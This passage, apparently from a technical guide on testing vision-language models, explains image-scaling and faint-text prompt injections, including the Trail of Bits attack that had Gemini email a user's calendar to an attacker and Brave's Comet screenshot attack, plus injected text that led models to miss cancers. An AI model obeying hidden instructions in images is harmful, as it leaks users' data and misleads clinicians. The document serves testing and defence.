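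When software shrinks an image, it computes each new pixel from one or more old ones. Nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest method, copies one old pixel and ignores its neighbours. If it reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, so the model receives only 6.25 percent of the original pixels.

On a white page, an attacker could blacken only the sampled pixel in every block that a letter should cover. At full size, these pixels are isolated dots that blend at reading distance into an area about 6 percent dimmer than the paper. In the smaller copy, the dots sit side by side and form solid black letters. For a reduction by a factor of k in each direction, the attacker needs to control 1/k² of the pixels, which is 25 percent at a factor of 2 and about 1.6 percent at a factor of 8. Large reductions are therefore easier to exploit.

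Bilinear interpolation averages the 4 nearest pixels, and bicubic interpolation uses the nearest 16. In a fourfold reduction, plain bilinear sampling still ignores 12 of the 16 pixels in each block. Bicubic sampling uses all 16 but weights them very unequally. In one standard version of the formula, each of the four central pixels has a weight of about 0.32, while none of the twelve outer pixels has a weight larger than 0.04 in absolute value. The attacker can therefore concentrate on the central pixels, but must solve for the right values instead of copying them.

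Some software averages all the pixels in each block before sampling, a form of anti-aliasing. No pixel then has special influence, and the small picture looks much like the large one seen from further away.

Researchers described this weakness before LMMs existed. *Seeing is Not Believing*, a paper from the 2019 USENIX security conference, used it to make image-recognition services identify a different object from the one a person would see. El lado del mal's *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026) describes a picture of sheep that becomes a white wolf after scaling. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the recent work on LMMs to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig, in which Quiring and colleagues also proposed a defence. The older attacks swapped one object for another, but an attacker targeting an LMM can hide a written instruction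 to the model in the image.

### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) describes successful attacks on Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, on Google's Vertex AI Studio, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the agent service Genspark.

In the main demonstration, a user uploads a harmless-looking picture to the command-line tool. The software shrinks it, which makes an instruction legible in the copy the model receives. The model then uses Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The command line shows no preview, so the user never sees the smaller copy.

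The theft depended on a setting that approved every Zapier action without asking the user. Trail of Bits used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which had this setting on. Google's response is less certain. AllMind AI, in a machine-written summary of news coverage, reports that Google did not consider this a vulnerability in the default configuration, because a user has to disable a safeguard first. Both accounts can be true if they refer to different defaults, one for the Zapier connection and one for Google's own tool.

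The setting explains why the model could act without permission, but not why it received text that the user could not see. Vertex AI Studio also shows the user the full-size picture while the model gets a smaller version.

Trail of Bits doesn't mention a fix. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, names Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark again, but this doesn't show that they were retested. It is therefore unclear whether the original images still work on these products.

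A tester who uploads only one ready-made attack image could easily get a false negative, because the image may not suit the product's resizing method. Trail of Bits had to identify each product's method before attacking it, by uploading checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and looking for the blurring and colour errors that each method leaves. Software libraries also implement the same method differently, so an image made for one version of bicubic scaling may reveal nothing under another.

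Trail of Bits gives no success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports an 84.5 percent success rate for scaling attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the attack software adjusted each image in response to the model's answers. Existing attacks without that feedback averaged 32.1 percent, so an attacker who can keep trying is much more dangerous than one who has to prepare a single image in advance.

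### How much do current services shrink images?

An attacker needs a large reduction in image size, and newer services shrink images less. Under Anthropic's limit of 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, a fourfold reduction requires an image more than 10,000 pixels long. Under the 1,568-pixel limit for other Claude models, about 6,300 pixels is enough. OpenAI's example picture of 6,000 × 6,000 pixels shrinks by a factor of about 3.75 at high detail. An application that uses a model can also shrink images before sending them, for example to save money or make thumbnails, so the developer's limits alone don't determine the total reduction.

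*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how the amount of shrinking affects a related attack on newer models. In this attack, an image generator weaves letters into busy textures such as foliage, cloth and reptile scales. At full size, the fine detail distracts from the letters, but shrinking the image blurs that detail away. Anti-aliasing doesn't help much, because averaging also removes the fine detail and leaves the letters.

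They made 300 such images of 512 × 512 pixels, shrank them, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus to describe each version and any text in it. An image counted as a success if the model missed the hidden message at full size but reported it from the small copy. The average success rate was 58.75 percent for copies of 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68 percent at 128 × 128, 6.85 percent at 224 × 224 and 5.60 percent at 336 × 336. At 128 × 128, the rate ranged from 7.0 percent for Gemini to 30.7 percent for Claude.

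Shrinking an image to 64 pixels is a far more severe reduction than any in Anthropic's or OpenAI's published limits, so these images mainly threaten systems that work from thumbnails. The success criterion also compares two answers from a model without testing what people see. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people can't see the words, and someone who views the picture as a small icon might read them immediately.

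### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Attacks that use faint text work without any resizing. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes one that Chaikin, of the browser company Brave, found in October 2025. It targeted Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can answer questions about a screenshot and operate websites.

The attacker puts faint light-blue text on a yellow background in a web page. A user takes a screenshot of the page and asks the assistant about it. Software extracts the words, possibly with a separate character-recognition program, and passes them to the language model without marking them as part of the page. The model then treats them as if the user had typed them. In the demonstration, the user asked only who the author was, but the assistant looked up the user's email address and sent it to an outside website.

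The colours explain why a person and a model can differ so much here. People rely mostly on differences in brightness to read small print, and yellow and light blue are both bright. Their standard web versions have a contrast ratio of only about 1.4, on a scale from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white. But their blue values differ by 230 out of a possible 255, so software that uses the red, green and blue values can easily separate letters that look washed out to a reader.

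Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Willison's commentary on Brave's post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, notes that the post doesn't make clear whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity as saying that it had fixed an earlier flaw, which Brave disclosed in August, but includes no such statement about the screenshot attack. It also quotes a Perplexity post of 22 October that calls prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

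Later work suggests that the problem is not specific to Comet. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026) wrote instructions into ordinary photographs, choosing the region, letter size and colour to make them hard to notice. They tried 12 wordings and several ways of placing the text, and the best combination worked on GPT-4-turbo in up to 64 percent of cases. That figure applies to an attacker who has already found the best combination. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security, claims in a press release that near-invisible text also works on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5.

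### Hidden text in medical images

The most detailed measurements come from medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

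The instruction reached the model as typed text, as writing in the image, or as writing in another image shown just before that image. The writing was large and clear, low in contrast, or tiny. The team repeated every test three times and made 594 attacks in total. A physician judged whether each answer had missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed the cancer, no attack | Missed the cancer, with an attack |
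|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The column without an attack is needed to interpret the attack figures. Reka missed cancers in 92 percent of attacked cases, but it missed 41 percent without an attack. The attack figures also combine all three routes, including typed instructions that involve no hidden writing.

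GPT-4o and Reka missed about as many cancers with faint or tity text as with large, clear text. Lowering the text's contrast reduced the miss rate from 58 to 33 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 69 to 14 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus missed 35 percent with no attack, so the faint text apparently had no harmful effect on that model.

Resizing may account for part of the difference between models. The images that combined a scan with written instructions were 4,457 pixels wide, nearly three times Anthropic's 1,568-pixel limit. Shrinking them would have blurred thin, faint strokes before the Claude models received them. Without the resized images, we can't tell whether Claude failed to read the text or never got a legible copy.

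Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny text as not obvious to human observers, but they do not report testing this with human readers. The faint letters were dark grey on a nearly black background. Someone glancing at an office monitor might well miss them, but a radiologist who brightens a scan in a darkened room to look for subtle shadows could accidentally make them visible.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended the work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. In one experiment, they added text that falsely reported no bleeding to ten clips of visible bleeding. The text appeared as an obvious overlay, as small red letters, or in the style of the device information that surgical screens normally show. The table gives the share of answers that correctly reported bleeding.

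| Model | No text | Obvious overlay | Device-style text | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

With ten clips, a gap of 10 points could be chance. The larger gaps suggest that less conspicuous text usually did less harm, but o4-mini-high's response to the device-style text is the clear exception. A surgeon can see device-style text clearly but has learned to ignore the labels around the edge of the screen, so an attacker can hide text from a person by making it look routine.

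Video also lets an attacker hide text by showing it briefly. Across all the tasks in the study, o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 65 to 39 percent when text appeared in a short burst at the end of the clip, and to 24 percent when the text stayed on screen throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 80 to 73 percent with the late burst, but to 50 percent with the constant text. Zhang and colleagues describe the brief attacks as affecting individual frames. At ordinary frame rates, a single frame lasts a few hundredths of a second, which is too short for most people to read a sentence.

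### Why people miss text that they are able to see

These attacks seem to contradict the LMM-JND study, in which people noticed text watermarks at about 2 percent opacity while GPT-4o reported them only at about 25 percent. By those figures, a person should notice hidden text that is much too faint for the model to report.

But people in that study were watching for a change, whereas a recruiter or browser user is looking for something else. To notice a faint line, they first have to look at the right part of the page, because human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. If a recruiter looked at that part of the margin on only 5 percent of CVs, and saw the line 90 percent of the time when they did, they would notice it on 4.5 percent of CVs. The model's encoder, by contrast, processes every patch, including the empty margins.

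The models' task also differed, because they had to compare two pictures, while an attack needs them only to read the text. The oncology study gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its faint letters were 17 grey levels brighter than their background, about the same difference as white text at 7 percent opacity would produce there. This is well below GPT-4o's reported 25 percent threshold for watermarks, yet faint text misled GPT-4o about as often as clear text did.

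The comparison is inexact because letters on plain black are easier to read than a watermark across a busy photograph. Still, anyone who treated 25 percent as a safety limit would have missed an attack that worked, so testers need to measure the effect threshold for hidden writing directly.

### Does better reading make a model easier to attack?

A model can't follow an instruction it can't read, so better reading should give attackers more to work with. Whether it actually leads to more harm depends on two other things:

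$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it})$$

Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages and measured separately how often two agents using the pages read the hidden instructions and how often they followed them. The Gemini-3-Flash agent reported the instruction in 67.67 percent of cases and acted on it in 4.00 percent. The GPT-4o agent reported it in 30.33 percent and acted on it in 3.67 percent. Gemini followed about 6 percent of the instructions it read, compared with about 12 percent for GPT-4o, so its better reading gave the attacker almost no advantage.

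If each agent saw all 300 images, the rates correspond to 12 actions for Gemini and 11 for GPT-4o, compared with 7 and 5 on pages with baseline images. These counts are so small that chance could explain the differences. The low rates agree with Khodayari and colleagues' results for hidden instructions in web pages, where compliance never exceeded 8 percent.

The two Claude models in the oncology study suggest that both effects can occur at once. Faint text seems to have had no effect on Claude 3 Opus, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33 percent of cancers with faint text and 17 percent without it. The newer model may have been affected because it could read text that the older one couldn't. Across all the attacks, however, the newer model missed fewer cancers, 57 percent compared with 70 percent. This comparison covers only one pair of models and 18 patients, so it is weak evidence at most.

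In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro against every kind of injected text, so a newer model is not always easier to attack, even if it reads better. None of these experiments changed a model's reading ability while keeping everything else the same, which would be the only direct way to test whether better reading makes a model easier to attack.

Higher image resolution has a more predictable effect. It leaves less room for resizing attacks but lets more tiny text through. Letters 8 pixels high in a 4,457-pixel-wide image shrink to less than 3 pixels under a 1,568-pixel limit, which is too few to form most letters. Under a 2,576-pixel limit, they keep more than 4 pixels and may become legible. A developer who raises the limit should therefore repeat the tests for tiny text, even if the model hasn't changed.

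### A test for hidden text

The tester should first save the exact image that the model receives. With an open model, the developer can record the pixel values just before they enter the encoder. With a closed model, the developer can resize the image to fit the service's limits, so that the service won't need to shrink it, and save a copy before sending it. A tester working with someone else's finished app can't do either, and has to infer the resizing method from test patterns, as Trail of Bits did.

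Testers can use the saved copy of the preprocessed image to tell why an attack failed. If the text is missing from the copy, preprocessing removed it, and the attack might work at a different image size. If the text is still legible but the model doesn't report it, the model failed to read it.

Next, the tester varies contrast, letter height and resizing method one at a time, then tries the most promising combinations. The tester should measure letter height in pixels after resizing, because the same font size can produce letters of very different sizes in the model's copy. Images for the resizing test have to be made for the specific method being tested, and the tester should include a version with anti-aliasing if the product might use it.

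A tester needs separate conversations to measure whether a model can read hidden text and whether it obeys that text. To measure reading, the tester asks the model to transcribe all the text in the image. Some images should contain no hidden text, because models sometimes invent words. To measure obedience, the tester gives the model its normal task without mentioning text. Asking about text would prompt the model to look for it, which would make the risk to an ordinary user look higher or lower than it is. Zhao and colleagues asked their four models what text they could see, so the 58.75 percent comes from models that had been prompted to look for text.

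The hidden instruction should request something harmless and easy to recognise, such as adding a particular reference number to a summary. When testing an agent, the tester uses dummy accounts and records the agent's actions instead of asking about them afterwards. Every image also needs a matching copy without the text. If a model recommends a job candidate both with and without the hidden line, the line did not change the recommendation. A copy with the instruction in large black letters shows how often the model follows text that it can certainly read.

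The table shows invented example results for an LMM that ranks CVs. The last column assumes that the model is equally likely to follow the line whether or not the recruiter notices it.

| Contrast ratio | Model reads it | Model obeys it | Recruiters notice it | Obeyed and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 5% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 11% | 10% | 9.9% |
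| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 5.4% |
| 21 | 99% | 12% | 97% | 0.4% |

The text is most dangerous at a ratio of 1.5, where a few recruiters notice the line but the model follows it twice as often as at 1.2. A tester who tried only text that no recruiter noticed would find no risk, and one who stopped at 1.2 would report about half the real risk.

To find out what people notice, the tester should give them their ordinary work. Recruiters could rank a set of CVs on their own monitors at their usual speed, with one altered CV among them and no warning about hidden text. Afterwards the tester asks whether anything looked odd. The tester then shows them the altered page, asks them to search it, and explains the purpose of the test. The difference between the two results shows how much noticing the text depends on attention. Previews and confirmation steps, which are covered under the defence tests, can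 change both results.

Each person can take the unwarned test only once, since someone who has found one hidden line will look for others. The sample size is therefore the number of people, not the number of CVs. If none of 30 recruiters notices the line, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about 10 percent. It would take about 300 recruiters to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

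Testers also need many trials when an agent rarely obeys hidden instructions. If an agent obeys 4 percent of the time, as in the web-agent experiment, a test with 50 attempts has a 13 percent chance of never seeing it obey. It takes about 75 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it obey at least once.

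## Testing for visible changes that a model misses

A model can miss an important change that a person sees. This is the opposite of what happens with hidden text and computed perturbations, which make a model react to something people don't notice. *ReactBench* (2026), a benchmark of multimodal errors, includes a photograph of a tennis match and a copy without the billboard behind the net. When asked what had changed behind the net, a model replied that it saw no significant change, even though the question implied that there was one. An insurer's model could similarly miss a difference between a driver's repair bill and the garage's copy.

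### Why a model misses what people see

Preprocessing and token merging can remove or weaken a detail, but coarse tokens can't fully explain why models miss visible changes. SmolVLM-256M has some of the coarsest tokens, yet it did best on the edited photographs in MagicBrush. Each of its tokens covers 64 × 64 pixels, compared with about 14 × 14 for LLaVA-OneVision, according to figures from Chen and colleagues.

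Training also teaches networks to ignore details. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs to show that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a classifier's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards a network for assigning high probability to the correct label. Once a network uses one cue that gives the right label, learning the others improves its training score very little, so an attacker can change those cues without affecting the network's output.

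Expectations learned from language can also override the image. When a photographer focuses on a house through a wire fence, the wires have blurred edges, but people still see that the fence is in front. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (unrelated to the robot study of the same name), Herrington and Swift (2026) found that blurring the edge of the object in front could easily fool models about depth. They suggest this is likely because a verbal rule, "sharp edge means closer", overrides the visual evidence. The rule works for many photographs because people often focus on the nearest thing of interest, but it fails when the camera focuses on something behind a nearer object, as with the fence.

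Other work also finds that language strongly influences depth judgements. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) tested 12 models on scenes with five similar objects, one of them at a different distance, and asked whether that one was closer or farther. Accuracy was 47 to 56 percent, where guessing gives 50, and the answers depended heavily on how the question described the object. Focus was one of nine depth cues in the images. The commercial models were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

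### Medical findings that are no longer there

A question can also create an expectation. Most questions in medical training data are about findings that are present, so the question "Is there a polyp?" hints that there is one. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested how much current models rely on that hint.

Gurram used 219 images from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, each with an expert's outline of an abnormality. In one copy of each image, software replaced the abnormality with plausible tissue. In a control copy, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the abnormality intact. The correct answer to the question therefore changes only for the first copy.

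Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered correctly on 83 to 89 percent of the original and control images. They reported the abnormality in 41 to 62 percent of the copies from which it had been erased.

Some of those reports may not be mistakes. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, reported a finding in 54.7 percent of their readings of erased copies. The erasure may have left visible traces of disease, and the models may have reacted to them. The colonoscopy result is stronger because the physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked on those images, yet the nine models still reported 45 percent of the erased polyps.

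Gurram also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. The model still reported 1 percent of the erased polyps and 9.6 percent of all the erased abnormalities. The second figure is so far below the physicians' rate that the model may be failing to report findings that are still partly visible. It also missed all 48 collapsed lungs in a separate collection. Gurram traced this to a shortage of such cases in the first stage of training, compounded by a later stage that made the model more cautious. After retraining with more cases, the model found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients. The study is a preprint by a single researcher who also built the best-performing model, so a hospital should repeat the test on its own images.

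### Hateful messages in optical illusions

An image generator can arrange the light and dark areas of a harmless street scene so that a viewer sees the street up close and a word from farther away. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 1,860 such pictures from 62 hateful words and symbols. Three members of the team checked whether they could see the message in each picture. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 pictures, and in another 540 only with help such as blurring or zooming out.

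The table shows how often four systems flagged the plain message and how often they flagged the illusions the team had found obvious. Q16 is an openly available classifier for unsafe images.

| System | Plain words | Plain symbols | Words in obvious illusions | Symbols in obvious illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
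| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o recognised every message in plain form, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain its trouble with the illusions. Its rates are averages over three prompts, one of which stated that the picture contained an illusion. Even if every hidden word it flagged was flagged under that prompt, it caught at most 16 percent of hidden words when warned.

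Qu and colleagues then hid ordinary digits in 260 pictures and asked the models what they saw. The best model, Gemini 2, identified only 9.5 percent of them, which suggests that the models fail to perceive hidden content rather than being reluctant to call it hateful. The vision encoder partly explains this failure. CLIP, an encoder used in many open models, produced vectors that clustered by scene regardless of the hidden message.

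Blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3 to 70 percent, and Q16's from 21 to 82 percent. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that shrinking a picture can reveal letters hidden in its texture. But these rates cover only hateful pictures, so a moderator would still need to measure how many harmless ones the models flag after the same treatment. The newest models in the test were GPT-4o and Gemini 2, and later models may do better.

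### Altered documents

A forged document belongs in this category only if people would notice the forgery, and experienced reviewers often don't. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to replace the holder's identity on 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms with three invented identities. The editing preserved the original fonts and layout but left some account and taxpayer numbers inconsistent, and the researchers deliberately kept those errors.

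Three people with experience in loan processing or underwriting each reviewed one set of documents, without knowing that anyone had altered them. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6 percent) mentioned something the forgery had changed, and all 14 were about numbers that didn't match. The reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features.

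Detection depended on where the contradiction was. Reviewers caught 9 of 23 files with contradictory numbers inside the same document, 5 of 78 with contradictions only between documents, and none of the 31 without a contradiction. The sample is small, and because it contained no genuine files, it can't show how often reviewers would wrongly accuse an honest applicant. Ren and colleagues work with a company that sells forgery detection and has an interest in the result.

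A loan officer who has only a cleanly edited statement may be unable to see the change, just like an adjuster who has never seen the original bill. Asking a model to examine the image more closely won't help. Asking it to check that the account numbers match on every page is more promising, although Ren and colleagues did not test a model on this.

Cruder forgeries leave visible marks. A digit pasted into a photographed receipt may have different grain from the paper around it, and models seem to be poor at spotting such differences. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) asked 11 models to identify the difference between two similar images and found persistent failures on changes in noise and texture. Grok 4.3 did far worse on these changes than the open models Kimi K2.5 and K3. The benchmark doesn't measure detection of forged receipts, but an insurer should test whether a model can spot pasted digits before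 relying on it to do so.

### When resisting small changes causes errors

One defence against computed perturbations is to train a model to give the same answer whenever an image changes by less than a set amount. This can create the opposite weakness, where the model misses a visible change that should alter its answer because the change falls below that amount.

Suppose an insurer's model checks whether a driver's photo of a bill matches the garage's copy, which shows a total of 310. The driver adds strokes that close the left side of the 3, turning it into an 8. People read the digit as an 8 once the strokes are 100 grey levels darker than the paper, but a shadow can darken the bill by 120 levels without changing the total.

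The insurer doesn't want honest customers rejected because of shadows, so it makes the model give the same answer after any change of up to 120 levels per pixel value. The forged strokes are within that limit. The model answered "match" for the honest bill, so it must also answer "match" for the forged one. With a limit of 80 levels, the model could reject the forged bill, but a shadow could also make it reject the honest one. No single limit gives the right answer in both cases.

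In general, let O(x) be the correct answer for image x, and let ε*(x) be the smallest change that makes a different answer correct:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\neq O(x)\}$$

Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image with a different correct answer. If a model is right about x and gives the same answer for every image within a radius ε that is at least ε*(x), it is wrong about at least one of those images. Better training can't remove this error as long as the model's answer stays constant within that radius.

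Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) generalize this argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An ideal distance measure would rank every harmless change to an image as smaller than every meaningful one, but they prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification problem.

The experiments used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Researchers altered digits to make people read them differently, while keeping the changes within the limits that robust models are supposed to withstand. One model had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87 percent accuracy on the test set for changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 grey levels. On 100 altered digits within this limit, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time.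 On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it treated the original label as the right answer even when the changes had turned the digit into a different one.

Undefended models made fewer of these mistakes. When a change of up to 0.3 altered how people read an image, an undefended model's output matched the new reading in 33 percent of cases, while the output of a model trained to resist changes of that size never did. These percentages are based on few images, because only 21 of 100 automated attempts at this limit changed people's reading. However, the pattern was the same for other robust models and limits. Jacobsen (2019) also reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended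 ones.

The limits in these experiments are far larger than the 4/255 or 8/255 typical of attacks on LMMs. A change of 8 levels won't turn a clearly printed 3 into an 8, so robustness to such changes is harmless when a model reads receipts. The same robustness could cause errors in radiology, because a change that small can erase a faint abnormality from a scan. If a tumour is only 8 levels brighter than the tissue around it, a model that correctly reports it and never changes its answer within 8/255 will still report the tumour after someone has erased it.

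Tramèr and colleagues tested digit classifiers, so their results don't show how large the trade-off is in LMMs. The closest evidence for LMMs is indirect and comes from the noise test by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, in which the performance of two models fell most where they were most sensitive. The LMM-JND study compares finished models that differ in their encoders, training and size, so it can't isolate the effect of sharper perception on robustness. A direct test would be to train one LMM in several ways and measure both kinds of error each time. The logical argument applies to any model whose answer stays constant within too large a radius, but an ordinary LMM isn't guaranteed to give a constant answer and may make both errors on the same image.

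A partial solution is to teach a model which changes are harmless instead of how large a harmless change can be. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained their models on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the models agreed with people more often. But the models trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model. The defence tests cover how adversarially trained encoders perform in practice.

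### A test for missed changes

Each test item is an original image with two altered copies. One copy has an edited detail that should change the model's answer, and the other has a similar edit that should not.

| Deployment | Decisive difference | Matched irrelevant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checker | One digit of the total | A mark of the same size and darkness in the margin |
| Content moderator | A prohibited word formed by a street scene | A harmless word formed by the same scene |
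| Medical image reader | An erased abnormality | An erased patch of healthy tissue of the same shape |
| Browser agent | A changed label on the button it is about to press | A changed label on a link it doesn't need |

The irrelevant edit has to use the same tool as the decisive one. Otherwise, a model could appear to notice the missing abnormality when it has only noticed the editing. Gurram found that a model trained without matched control edits wrongly denied 43 percent of the abnormalities that were still present after an edit by an unfamiliar tool. Training with matched control edits lowered the rate to between 16 and 23 percent.

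A miss is a decisive pair for which the answer stays the same. A false alarm is an irrelevant pair for which it changes. Gurram's evidence sensitivity gap combines the two:

$$\text{gap} = (1-\text{miss rate}) - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

A model has a gap of zero if it always gives the same answer or reacts equally to every edit. If a claims checker misses 10 percent of altered totals and wrongly rejects 70 percent of bills with only a mark in the margin, its gap is 0.20 (0.90 minus 0.70). A checker that misses 40 percent and wrongly rejects 5 percent has a gap of 0.55 (0.60 minus 0.05). The tester should report both error rates with the gap, because an insurer may care much more about one kind of error.

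Separating the rates also shows when an apparent improvement is only a change in caution. Gurram tried twelve variations in training or system design and 270 decision rules. Any that seemed more useful did so because the model denied findings or referred cases to a doctor more often. None was better at telling erased abnormalities from intact ones when the editing tool was unfamiliar.

The model also has to identify the right change. In another *ReactBench* example, the edit replaced a player's white trousers, but the model claimed that a glove had become a bat. *VDiff-Bench* checks for this by offering the true difference, two plausible false ones and "no difference" as answers. A tester should be careful about adding "not sure", because Liu and colleagues found that models almost always chose it. If the real system can refer a case to a person, the test needs that option, and the tester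 should count referrals separately.

A model can misread an image and still give the correct final answer. Kanade and Ganu, in *Do You See Me*, found perception errors in 29 percent of a leading model's correct answers on a set of reasoning problems. Testers should therefore require a claims checker to state the total it read on each bill. They can also replace the image with a plain grey one, as *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) does. If a model reports a polyp in the grey image, it is answering from the question alone.

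General benchmark scores cannot replace testing with these pairs. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) reports that GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks but did worse on simple tasks with geometric shapes.

As in the threshold tests, people should do the same task as the model, here at their normal speed and with genuine documents and irrelevant edits included. The tester should also record which pairs the people and the model each missed. Suppose adjusters miss 30 percent of the altered totals and the model misses 20 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 6 percent. If the same alterations tended to fool both, the overlap could be as high as 20 percent, in which case adding an adjuster would catch none of the forgeries the model missed.

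## Testing whether defences hold

Developers can add defences at several points. They can compress, shrink or blur the image before it reaches the model, retrain the vision encoder, or run the model on many noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer. They can also limit the actions that the model's answer can trigger. A tester has to measure both the attacks a defence stops and the harm it does to ordinary use, because making images unreadable would block every attack.

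### Compression

JPEG compression discards fine detail, and most computed perturbations consist of fine detail. Recompressing every upload takes almost no computing time, so the main drawback is any change in the model's answers to benign images.

The MME experiment by Chen and colleagues measured this cost by compressing images to each model's own reported threshold, although its aim was smaller files rather than security. GPT-4o received images at quality 60 out of 100 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 57, and neither model's answers changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received them at quality 3 and changed an average of about 16 percent of its answers on 12 of the 14 types of task. LLaVA-OneVision-72B changed answers on only four types, and never more than 11.4 percent, even though its images were at quality 16. A model's reported threshold is therefore a poor guide to how far images can be compressed before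 its answers change.

A single setting for all five models worked better. At quality 60, only InternVL2.5-78B changed any answers, 2.7 percent on artworks and 5.3 percent on celebrities. At quality 55, it changed answers on every type of task. That is a surprisingly sharp difference for five points of quality, and the test is worth repeating. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so it can't show whether a claims checker would misread a blurred digit. None of the images had been attacked, so the experiment measures how much compression changes the models' answers, but not how well it protects against attacks.

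### Resizing, blurring and added noise

Shrinking an image weakens a perturbation if neighbouring pixels change independently. Suppose software averages each 4 × 4 block into one pixel, and an attacker has raised or lowered every value by 4 grey levels in a noise-like pattern. Averaging 16 random changes reduces their typical size by a factor of √16 = 4, to about 1 level. If the attacker instead shifts all 16 pixels in a block by 4 levels in the same direction, the averaged pixel also shifts by 4 levels.

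Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, built perturbations on this principle for people to add to their own photographs, so that AI image editors could not turn them into convincing forgeries. The photograph's owner is in the attacker's position, and the editor is in the position of the model under attack. Guo and colleagues prove, under a simplified model of the encoder, that resizing methods that average pixels do not reduce the protection available to an owner who knows the reduction factor. An attacker often knows this factor too, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their size limits.

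When the reduction factor is unknown, their method, SRIM, repeatedly strengthens the perturbation at whichever size it is currently weakest. They tested it on 160 photographs with a median of 11.3 megapixels and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They scored each perturbation by comparing an editor's outputs for the altered and original photographs, using a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures. On one editor, SRIM's lowest average score across reductions of 2 to 8 times was 0.463. The best earlier method's was 0.192, even with its perturbations averaged over many sizes.

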